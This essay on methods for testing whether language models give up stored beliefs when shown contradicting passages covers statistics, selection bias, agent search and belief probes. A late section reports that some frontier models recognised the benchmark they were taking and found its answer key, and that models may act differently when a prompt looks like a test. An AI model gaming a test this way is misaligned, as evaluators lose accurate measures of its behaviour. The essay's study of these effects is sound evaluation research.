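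Popularity, though easy to measure, may be the wrong property to adjust for. Fouilhé and colleagues used the frequency of a country's name in ordinary text as a stand-in for how familiar its capital would be. Of the 31 models they tested, 17 gave the true capital despite a contradicting statement clearly more often when the country was familiar. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model, familiarity made essentially no difference. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, or that word frequency is a poor guide to the training data. For a model like Qwen3-32B, reweighting by popularity would add noise without correcting anything.

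Matching models on confidence is more relevant, and a tester can do this if they have recorded how often each model repeats the answer it already holds. But one model may resist passages better because it is more confident, and comparing models at equal confidence removes that part of the difference.

However the facts are grouped, combining the groups' rates into one score requires choosing weights, and that choice can decide which model looks better. Suppose model A follows the passage on 10% of well-known facts and 70% of obscure ones, while model B does so on 30% and 50%. With an even mix, both score 40%. If 80% of the facts are well known, A scores 22% and B scores 34%, but if only 20% are, A scores 58% and B scores 46%. Publishing the rate for each group lets readers weight the groups to match what their own users are likely to ask about.

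### Item-response models

Item-response models come from educational testing, where students often sit different versions of an exam. They estimate the difficulty of each item and the ability of each student together. The simplest, the Rasch model, carries over easily. If *p* is the probability that a model follows the passage on an item, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* + *β*

where *θ* is the model's general tendency to follow passages and *β* is how persuasive the item is. In the two-model example, following rates of 20% and 60% correspond to log-odds of about −1.4 and 0.4, so the obscure items have a *β* that is 1.8 higher. Once the fit accounts for this, both models get the same *θ*, despite raw scores of 28% and 48%.

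The comparison works only if something connects the two tests. Otherwise, the fit can't distinguish a gullible model given ordinary items from an ordinary model given persuasive ones. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes the two usual connections, called anchors: items that appear in several tests, or examinees who take several tests. It uses the second, with the same language models answering every subset of a large collection. This is harder in a belief test, because an item that contradicts one model's beliefs may agree with another's.

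Two models asked the same question may still get different tests. If they start with opposite answers about Kodimunai, they get opposite passages, and one passage may be more persuasive than the other. The question can link their results only if both models start with the same answer and get the same contradicting passage.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combines a common core with items made for each model. It calibrates a set of anchor items on a panel of reference models, keeping an item only if at least one of those models passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. If a new model is too strong or too weak for these anchors, the method generates more items near that model's limits and places them on the same scale. A contradiction test could likewise use widely held facts as its core and add items on each model's more unusual beliefs. But the core limits how accurately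 the added items can be placed on the scale, and a model with few suitable anchors will get an imprecise *θ*.

A deeper problem is that the Rasch model assumes a single ranking, in which a model with a higher *θ* is more likely to follow the passage on every item. The common two-parameter version lets some items separate models more sharply than others, but it keeps this assumption. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the assumption can fail badly for ordinary accuracy. The study covered 1,348 models and 5,761 reasoning questions. Two versions of Llama-3-70B differed by only seven correct answers in total, yet one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. Two versions of Mistral-7B scored nearly the same on a 250-item task, but one led by about 30 points when the correct option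 was A, and the other by about 35 when it was C.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues handle this by giving each model and each item a position on a map and subtracting the distance between them:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* + *β* − distance

Their data come from over a thousand models. *Task Matters* tested six, which gives at most six results per item, far too few to estimate a map reliably. Differences between models on particular items matter even more in a belief test, because they partly reflect which facts each model knows.

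A model's existing beliefs also affect which results are missing. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fit an item-response model to incomplete data using only the model–item pairs that have a result, and their estimates held up under several simulated patterns of missing data. In a belief test, though, a result is missing because the model had no stable answer to the question. The model would probably have followed the passage most readily on those questions, so the remaining results will make it look more resistant to contradiction than it is.

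### Comparing conditions within one model

A tester can avoid these adjustments by comparing each model only with itself. When told to use their own knowledge, all six of Sun and colleagues' models did best with an agreeing passage and worst with a plausible contradiction. Because each comparison is within one model, this finding doesn't depend on the six test sets being alike.

However, subtracting the control score does not make the sizes of the drops comparable. If both models in the earlier example score 100% on their own-knowledge tasks with agreeing passages, contradictions lower their scores by 28 and 48 points, so the false difference remains. It's safe to say that plausible contradictions lower the scores of both GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-14B, but much less safe to conclude from their drops of 55.5 and 51.0 points that contradictions affect GPT-5.2 more.

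Sun and colleagues also repeated the analysis on only the questions a model got right with the agreeing passage, which should remove most failures caused by the format. Their published figures seem to contain an averaging error. OLMo2-7B's scores on the own-knowledge task are 100% with the agreeing passage, 50.0% with a plausible contradiction, 33.3% with an explained one and 25.0% with an implausible one, which are the running averages of 100, 0, 0 and 0.

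Undoing the same averaging changes Mistral-7B's three contradiction scores from 63.5%, 43.7% and 45.3% to about 27%, 4% and 50%. These are close to its results on all the questions (18.4%, 6.4% and 51.4%), so the corrected scores support the paper's claim that the pattern persists. The published scores would wrongly suggest that Mistral resists plausible contradictions better than implausible ones. For OLMo2-7B, the corrected passage-only scores are 75%, 62.5% and 75%. All three are multiples of one eighth, so the restricted set may contain as few as eight questions.

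### Publishing the whole selection funnel

Readers can judge a comparison better if they know what each model's filter removed. Reporting this takes almost no extra work, because the tester already has the data. Sun and colleagues report the losses at each stage for their five open models, so readers can tell that the probe, not the validation, caused the differences. They report only the final count for GPT-5.2.

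A fuller account would also break down the questions lost at the probe by cause. A model that accepted both answers to 12,000 questions has a different problem from one that rejected both or one whose answers changed with the wording. The account would also give the mix of subjects and popularity before and after the filter, and the number of held answers each pair of models shares, so that readers could tell whether a direct comparison on common items is possible.

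### Testing one model on another's questions

If the tests can't be matched, giving every model a set built for one of them can bias the comparison against that one. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models in turn to remove easy examples from four language-understanding datasets, then ranked all 18 on what was left. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, on a test filtered with the same underlying model. The rankings also changed with the choice of filtering model, and stronger filters left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

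Their filter removed questions that a model found easy, whereas a belief test keeps questions that a model answers firmly, so the bias should run the other way. Suppose models A and B both follow passages on 20% of the facts they hold firmly and 60% of the rest, and each firmly holds half of the facts in the other's set. On A's questions, A follows the passage 20% of the time and B 40%. On B's questions, the figures are reversed. A tester who used only one model's questions would conclude that this model was more resistant. Testing both models on both sets exposes the bias, and the result is more credible if the same model is more resistant on both. Before making the comparison, the tester has to remove questions on which the second model already agrees with the passage, because the passage doesn't contradict what that model believes.

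Selection doesn't always affect the selecting model's relatives most. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) used a small DeepSeek model to discard easy programming problems, and this lowered the scores of smaller models from other developers, such as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, more than those of the DeepSeek series. A tester therefore has to check for the bias in each case. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety, compares models whose families helped to filter its questions with models from other families, but the result is hard to interpret because the filtering families included some of the strongest models. A cleaner check is to compare the exact version that did the filtering with other versions from the same family, but Claude was the only family in that study with a version that both filtered questions and was tested on them.

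### Successive versions of one model

Developers often want to know whether a new version of a model resists false passages better than the last one. Giving each version a test built from its own answers can make the new version look worse even if it has only improved. Suppose the old version answers 600 questions correctly and follows contradicting passages on 20% of them. The new version does the same on those 600, but it also correctly answers 300 additional questions about obscure facts, and it follows the passage on 60% of those. Its overall rate is (120 + 180) / 900, or 33%, which is higher only because its test includes the additional questions.

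Reusing the old version's test is risky because the new version may give different answers from memory. Luo and colleagues had this concern about ConflictQA, a collection built by Xie and colleagues. Its "memory" answers came from GPT-4 when the collection was made, and newer models may answer differently, so Luo and colleagues rechecked every question with their own five models.

It's better to probe both versions in the same way and sort the questions into four groups:

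- **Same answer in both versions:** These questions, with identical passages, give a fair comparison of how each version treats a contradiction.
- **Answer only in the new version:** These show how firmly it holds what it has apparently learned.
- **Answer only in the old version:** The new version may have forgotten the fact, or the probe may no longer bring it out.
- **Different answers:** The passage that contradicted the old version may now agree with the new one, so each version needs its own contradiction.

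The first group matters because versions of a model can respond to passages very differently even when they share most of their training. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with further-trained versions of them, using the same facts and false statements. Across all six kinds of fact, the further training lowered the average probability of the remembered answer by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 family. In Ministral-3, that probability rose by 20.9 points for the instruction-tuned versions and fell by 5.0 for the reasoning versions. Such shifts could reflect a change in recall as well as in how closely the model follows the prompt, so each version also needs a score without the false statement.

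As a series of releases grows longer, the set of answers that every version shares will keep shrinking. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, uses overlaps between the benchmarks that different models took to place models from different years on one scale of capability, even if the oldest and newest never took the same test. A developer could likewise compare each version with the next on the beliefs those two share. However, errors would build up with each comparison, and the questions used for the first pair of versions may be quite unlike those used for the last.

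## Whether the tests measure what they claim

Suppose a model says in the probe that the people of Kodimunai mostly fish, reads the passage about IT workers, and then answers "IT". The tester would like to conclude that the passage overrode a belief. That conclusion can be wrong if the passage doesn't contradict the model's first answer or if a biased judge misgraded the reply. Unequal test sets can also make comparisons with other models unreliable. Even if the tester fixes these problems, the probe and the test may measure different things, and the model may behave differently outside the test.

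### When the probe and the test disagree

Results on the agreeing passages are the clearest reason to doubt what the tests measure. Each passage supports an answer the model has already confirmed in several wordings, so the question should be easy for a model that has to answer from the passage. But in *Task Matters*, Mistral-7B chose that answer only 65.3% of the time and OLMo2-13B only 25.9%.

The wording of the passage-only prompt probably caused most of OLMo2-13B's failures. That prompt forbids any assumption beyond what the passage explicitly states. A model that followed it literally could refuse to name the most common occupation in Kodimunai, since neither passage states it. When Sun and colleagues instead told OLMo2-13B to combine its own knowledge with the agreeing passage, it chose the right answer 76.1% of the time, with the same questions and correct answers. The yes/no probe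 may also have recorded answers that these models never held, but this result shows that can't be the main problem for OLMo2-13B.

When the passages agreed with what it already believed, Mistral-7B scored between 54.4% and 65.3% across the four multiple-choice tasks, and the instruction made little difference. A weak probe or general trouble with the format is a more likely explanation for these scores.

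In their experiment with false statements, Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question could shift a model's preference for the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. Unrelated filler text could also have much the same effect as coherent supporting text. Switching from a yes/no probe to a multiple-choice test changes the question far more than rewording a phrase does. Testers can check for this effect by asking the test question in its final format, without a passage, and dropping any item on which the model doesn't repeat its recorded answer.

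A passage can also change which stored fact a model recalls. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies questions whose answer depends on a date. It treats recall as a choice among competing stored answers and traces two parallel routes by which the date affects that choice. Suppose a model has learned that Argentina won the men's World Cup in 2022 and France in 2018. Asked without a passage who the champions are, it answers "Argentina". If it answers "France" after reading a passage about the 2018 tournament, it hasn't given up any belief, because it already knew both facts.

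*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) measures how much of this stored knowledge a model produces. Its closed-book questions have several verified answers. A response is complete if it gives all of them and partial if it gives only some, and a wrong answer makes it a failure. With *C* complete and *P* partial responses, the completeness of the error-free responses is

*K* = *C* / (*C* + *P*)

If a model gives 20 complete and 60 partial responses, *K* is 25%. A free-answer probe would record each of the 60 partial responses as a single belief. The tester might then write a passage supporting one of the missing answers and call it a contradiction, even though the model may have stored that answer too.

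### Selecting the items a model got right

Because the control scores are low, Sun and colleagues repeat their analysis on only the questions that a model answered correctly when given the agreeing passage. This check does not include OLMo2-13B, the model that most needs it.

Keeping only the questions a model answered correctly with the agreeing passage also creates a new problem, because it sets the control score to 100% and counts lucky guesses as mastery. Suppose a model has a 65% chance of answering any question correctly, whichever passage it reads. The contradiction has no effect, so the model scores about 65% in both conditions. After the selection, the control score is 100% and the score with contradicting passages is still about 65%, so the selection alone produces a gap of about 35 points.

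This bias can only widen the gap. Of *n* questions, let *A* be the number the model gets right with the agreeing passage, *L* the number of those it gets wrong with the contradicting one, and *G* the number it gets right only with the contradicting one. The gap is (*L* − *G*)/*n* on all the questions and *L*/*A* on the selected ones. Since *A* can't exceed *n* and *G* can't be negative, the second figure is never smaller than the first.

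The effect is large for Mistral-7B. On the passage-only task with plausible contradictions, it scored 28.5% on all the questions and about 26% on the selected ones, after correcting for the apparent averaging error in the published table. These scores are close, but the gap from the control score is about 37 points on all the questions and about 74 on the selected ones.

OLMo2-7B's selected results are of little use even after the same correction, because they probably rest on only about ten questions.

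A tester can avoid the bias by running the agreeing condition twice, with the answer options in a different order the second time. The tester uses the first run to select the questions and the second to get the control score. In the example with no real effect, the model would score 65% on the second run, and the false gap would disappear.

### The model that writes the passages

*Task Matters* warns that a model may do better on text from a similar model. This warning applies to the paper's own results, because GPT-4o wrote the implausible passages and the added explanations, and one of the models tested was GPT-5.2, from the same developer.

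The comparison between agreeing passages and plausible contradictions should be safer, because both come from existing collections. But the two papers by Sun and colleagues disagree about the origin of most of those passages. *Task Matters* credits its main source, ConflictQA, to Wan, Wallace and Klein, and calls the passages realistic and factually verified. *Accurate but Not Humble* credits ConflictQA to Xie and colleagues, who had ChatGPT write their contradicting passages, many of which support false answers. Both papers report a pool of 13,667 questions, so they probably used the same data.

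If the later attribution is right, OpenAI models wrote much of the supposedly unedited text, and the "plausible" contradictions may include claims like the one that Néma is the capital of France. Anyone can settle this by checking the data that Sun and colleagues released.

Using the same generator for both conditions removes some of its influence. Luo and colleagues use the same prompt to generate a document supporting the correct answer and one supporting the wrong answer, without telling the generator which is which. The prompt also bans words such as "surprisingly" and "counterintuitive" that might give the false document away. This should keep the style similar, but the generator can still use its medical knowledge to detect that draining the space around the lung doesn't fit the stabbed patient's symptoms, so it has more to explain away in that document.

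Models occasionally flagged a conflict even in the documents written to support correct answers. Luo and colleagues suspect that the generation process added false or imprecise details. The invented references in the longer formats are one likely source. Testers should therefore report how often a model objects to these documents, and use that rate as a baseline for its objections to the documents supporting wrong answers.

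### Real documents

Ordinary documents are not written to change a language model's answer. When Kortukov and colleagues used real documents to correct wrong answers, the models usually gave the corrected answer. Across all six of their question sets, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B repeated their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, far below the highest rates Longpre and colleagues found using passages with swapped names.

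The low figures come from old models and also depend on a strict definition, under which a model keeps its answer only if it repeats it exactly. Asked which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, a model answered "malaria", but the document says cholera. If the model replied "he caught malaria" after reading the document, that would count as a different wrong answer. Different wrong answers made up about 21% of replies on average for both Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and some of them may be the original answer reworded.

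Other wrong answers are probably misreadings of the passage, which can be a bigger problem than the model repeating its earlier answer. On SearchQA, Llama2-7B repeated its wrong answer 2.2% of the time and gave a different wrong answer 36.3% of the time. The memorization ratio leaves out the different wrong answers, so it would be 3.5% and make the model seem much better at reading the passages than it was.

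Longpre and colleagues contradicted correct answers with false ones, while Kortukov and colleagues contradicted wrong answers with true ones, so comparing their results doesn't establish that artificial passages make models look more stubborn than they are. Kortukov and colleagues also took each wrong answer from a single closed-book reply without testing its stability, so many were probably guesses that almost any document would displace. A fair comparison would take a false answer that the model holds firmly and correct it once with a real document and once with a passage from an editor model.

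The more lasting finding is that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it also appeared somewhere in the document. Kortukov and colleagues confirmed this with experiments that changed the text. A biography of Tesla that mentions malaria in another context could therefore make that wrong answer harder to correct. Name-swapping can't reveal this failure because the software removes every mention of the old answer, but users are likely to encounter it because real documents often mention several people, places or diseases.

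Kortukov and colleagues suggest that this effect may also explain why the models Xie and colleagues tested often kept their own answer when shown one passage supporting that answer and one contradicting it. In that experiment, the prompt always contained the model's own answer.

### Conflicts that an agent runs into

An agent that searches the web may find evidence against its belief at any point in a long task. *Accurate but Not Humble* compares these natural conflicts with conflicts that the tester supplies at the start. To study the natural conflicts, Sun and colleagues chose questions on which a model stood by a wrong answer, then let an agent built on that model work for up to 50 steps.

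For all four agents with results, accuracy was 36 to 61 points lower with supplied conflicts than in the control condition, although part of that gap may come from requiring two answers. Natural conflicts had no consistent effect. In 15 comparisons across five agents and three collections, accuracy on the questions with a false belief was significantly lower in three cases, significantly higher in three, and not significantly different in nine.

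The natural conflicts and their controls use different questions, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. That difference explains the results better than the idea that a firm false belief helps an agent, which would be surprising. The control pool mixes questions the model already knows the answer to with questions on which it has no firm belief, and the proportions vary widely. The table compares this mix with the direction of the results, counting even small differences in accuracy.

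| Collection | Share of the control pool that the model already knew | Agents that did better on questions with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 0% to 5% | 5 of 5 |
| GAIA | 8% to 56% | 3 of 5 |
| MoNaCo | 21% to 71% | 1 of 5 |

On BrowseComp, the agents did worse than they did on control questions, most of which they knew nothing firm about. A model that holds an answer, even a wrong one, may know the subject better and so find searching easier. On MoNaCo, the model could already answer many of the control questions before it started. A false belief might do the same harm in both collections, and these comparisons wouldn't reveal it.

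The agents' reports to the user also differed between the two settings. When its final answer was wrong, the Nemotron agent admitted some uncertainty 68.0% of the time with supplied conflicts, but only 22.8% to 41.0% of the time with natural ones. Agents' F1 scores for noticing a supplied conflict ranged from 0 to 3.9, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 90.0 on BrowseComp. The low scores may be an artefact, because the judge for this measure reads only the steps before the final answer, and an agent can answer the questions with supplied conflicts in one step, with no earlier steps to read.

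These rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Sun and colleagues added a short clause asking agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, GPT-5 then admitted uncertainty in 60.7% of its wrong answers, up from 1.6%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Because the rate isn't a fixed property of the model, anyone who wants to know how an agent will handle conflicts in a particular product needs to test it with that product's prompt and tools.

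### Whether a stable answer is a belief

A model's probe might pass every check even if the model believes nothing. Philosophers disagree about what a belief is even in people, and their main positions imply different answers about whether language models have beliefs.

Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it will do. On this view, nobody needs to find the belief inside the system. A model that answers "fishing" however the question is worded, and also predicts that a ban on sea fishing would ruin the village, behaves as if it believes that the villagers fish, and this is enough to count as believing it, at least on this narrow subject.

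Jerry Fodor defended a more demanding view, in which a belief is an inner representation that causes behaviour together with the system's other beliefs and its desires. Stable answers are weak evidence of such a belief because developers first train a model to predict what people write, and people write many false things. A model that repeats a popular misconception may represent it as true, or may only represent that people tend to say it.

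The experiments give some support to each side. Dies and colleagues' measure of stability, which looks at how a claim fits with others, helped predict how much a model would change its answers under pressure, as one would expect if those answers formed something like a system of beliefs. But a preference that shifts by 95 points when someone rephrases the question is hard to count as a belief on either view.

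A model's reasoning can also suggest a different belief from its answer. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, Gemini and the two open-weight models flagged the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user, while Claude flagged it more often in the justification. Some models, particularly Gemini and Qwen, also told the user about a conflict but still adopted the document's answer. A tester who records only the final letter will count this as a belief overturned and miss that the model flagged the conflict.

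Most uses of the test don't require an answer to the philosophical question. Someone building a search system needs to know whether the model's closed-book answer predicts its output, and whether a passage changes that. The philosophical question matters more for claims that a model "changed its mind". A passage in the prompt doesn't alter the weights, so the model will normally return to its old answer once the passage is removed. Even with the passage present, the model may only be reporting the passage's contents.

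An indirect question can help show whether a model has accepted a passage's claim or is only reporting it. After the model reads about Kodimunai's IT workers, the tester could ask how a month-long ban on sea fishing would affect household incomes there. A model that has accepted the claim should predict a smaller loss than it did before reading the passage. If it answers "IT" to the direct question but still predicts that most households will lose their income, it has repeated the claim without using it to make the prediction.

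### Checking a probe with planted facts

Testers rarely know what a model learned about Kodimunai in training, so they can't check directly whether a probe has found the right answer unless they plant the facts themselves.

*Where Knowledge Collides* shows how to build such a model. Its researchers invented 2,000 people and wrote short biographies for them, with random words as the names of their universities and companies. For 1,000 of these people, they wrote a second biography that differed in one fact, such as the university. They then trained two copies of each of four small models, one on all the biographies and the other, the clean copy, on all but the contradictory ones.

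The study uses its models to look for the parts that handle conflicting facts. The same models would also work well for testing belief probes, which the study doesn't do. A good probe should recover the right university from the clean copy. For people with two biographies, it should show that the other copy is divided or has no settled answer. It should also find no beliefs about invented people who were in neither training set, and any it does find would show directly how often it reports a guess as a belief. Missed facts are harder to interpret, because a model doesn't necessarily learn everything in its training data.

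In both copies of GPT-2 XL, certainty about the next word rose steadily until about layer 40 of 48. It then kept rising in the clean copy but fell in the copy with contradictory facts. This suggests that output probabilities should reveal conflicting facts in a model's memory that a single greedy answer would hide.

However, planted facts may be easier to find than real ones. The researchers copied one layer's activations from the clean copy into the other copy and counted how often the answer changed to the one the clean copy had learned. They repeated this with facts about real subjects, again training one copy on altered versions. The table shows the result for the most effective layer.

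| Model | Invented people | Real subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% |

The researchers also found that attention heads devoted to just one of the two competing facts were far more common for invented people. That helps explain the difference, though scoring may have added to it, because answers about invented people only had to match on the first token, while those about real subjects had to match in full. Either way, good results on invented biographies would show that a probe can work, but the probe would still need checking on facts the model learned in the ordinary way.

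### Models that recognise the test

When a prompt looks like a test, a model may search harder for a trick than it would in ordinary use. Some frontier models have identified the benchmark they were taking and found its answer key. A belief-based test is partly protected against this because its key depends on the target model's own answers, so nobody can publish it in advance. A model could still find the questions and passages if somebody posts them online.

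Many test prompts are also easy to recognise as tests. People seldom paste in a paragraph about an Indian village, tell a model to ignore it, and offer aerospace engineering as one of four possible occupations. Luo and colleagues use much more natural requests, such as asking for help with study notes, but their documents may share a less obvious marker. The template for casual posts specifies 428 reactions, 61 comments and 6 reposts, and the published example has those numbers. If the other posts do too, a later model trained on the paper could recognise them.

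A tester can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The tester can also ask a separate copy of the model whether each prompt looks like a real request or a test. If the target model flags contradictions far more often in the prompts that look like tests, its overall score probably overstates how often it would warn a real user. This evidence is only suggestive, because the prompts that look like tests may also contain more obvious contradictions.

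### How long a test set lasts

Further training can change the answers a model gives without a passage, so test passages written to contradict those answers may no longer do so after the model is updated. Developers sometimes update a model without changing the name users see, so the tester may not know about the update.

The main text of *Accurate but Not Humble* gives GPT-5 as the model behind its OpenHands agent, but an appendix lists GPT-5.2. This may be a typo. If the probe used one model and the agent used the other, some of the recorded false beliefs belong to a model that was not tested.

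*FutureBench* (2026) offers a way to renew a test. It takes questions about dated news events, asks each model to answer them closed-book, and sorts them by whether that model knows the answer. Testers can repeat the procedure with the original questions to compare a new model with an old one, or with a new batch that is less likely to have leaked into training data.

A passage about a new event may not contradict anything the model believes. If a model finished training before an election, it can't have learned who won, so a passage about the result only gives it new information. Testers who want real contradictions have to use events old enough for the model to have learned about, which also gives the questions more time to leak. *FutureBench* also counts wrong answers as unknown, but it labels them separately from abstentions, so a tester could pick out the wrong answers and check which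 ones the model gives consistently.

Rebuilding a whole set for every release may take too much work. The tester can instead store the exact model version and date with each held answer, and retest a random sample before each new run. If 10 of 200 sampled answers have changed, roughly 5% of the set is out of date (95% interval about 2% to 8%), and the tester can decide whether the measured effect is large enough to trust despite the outdated answers.
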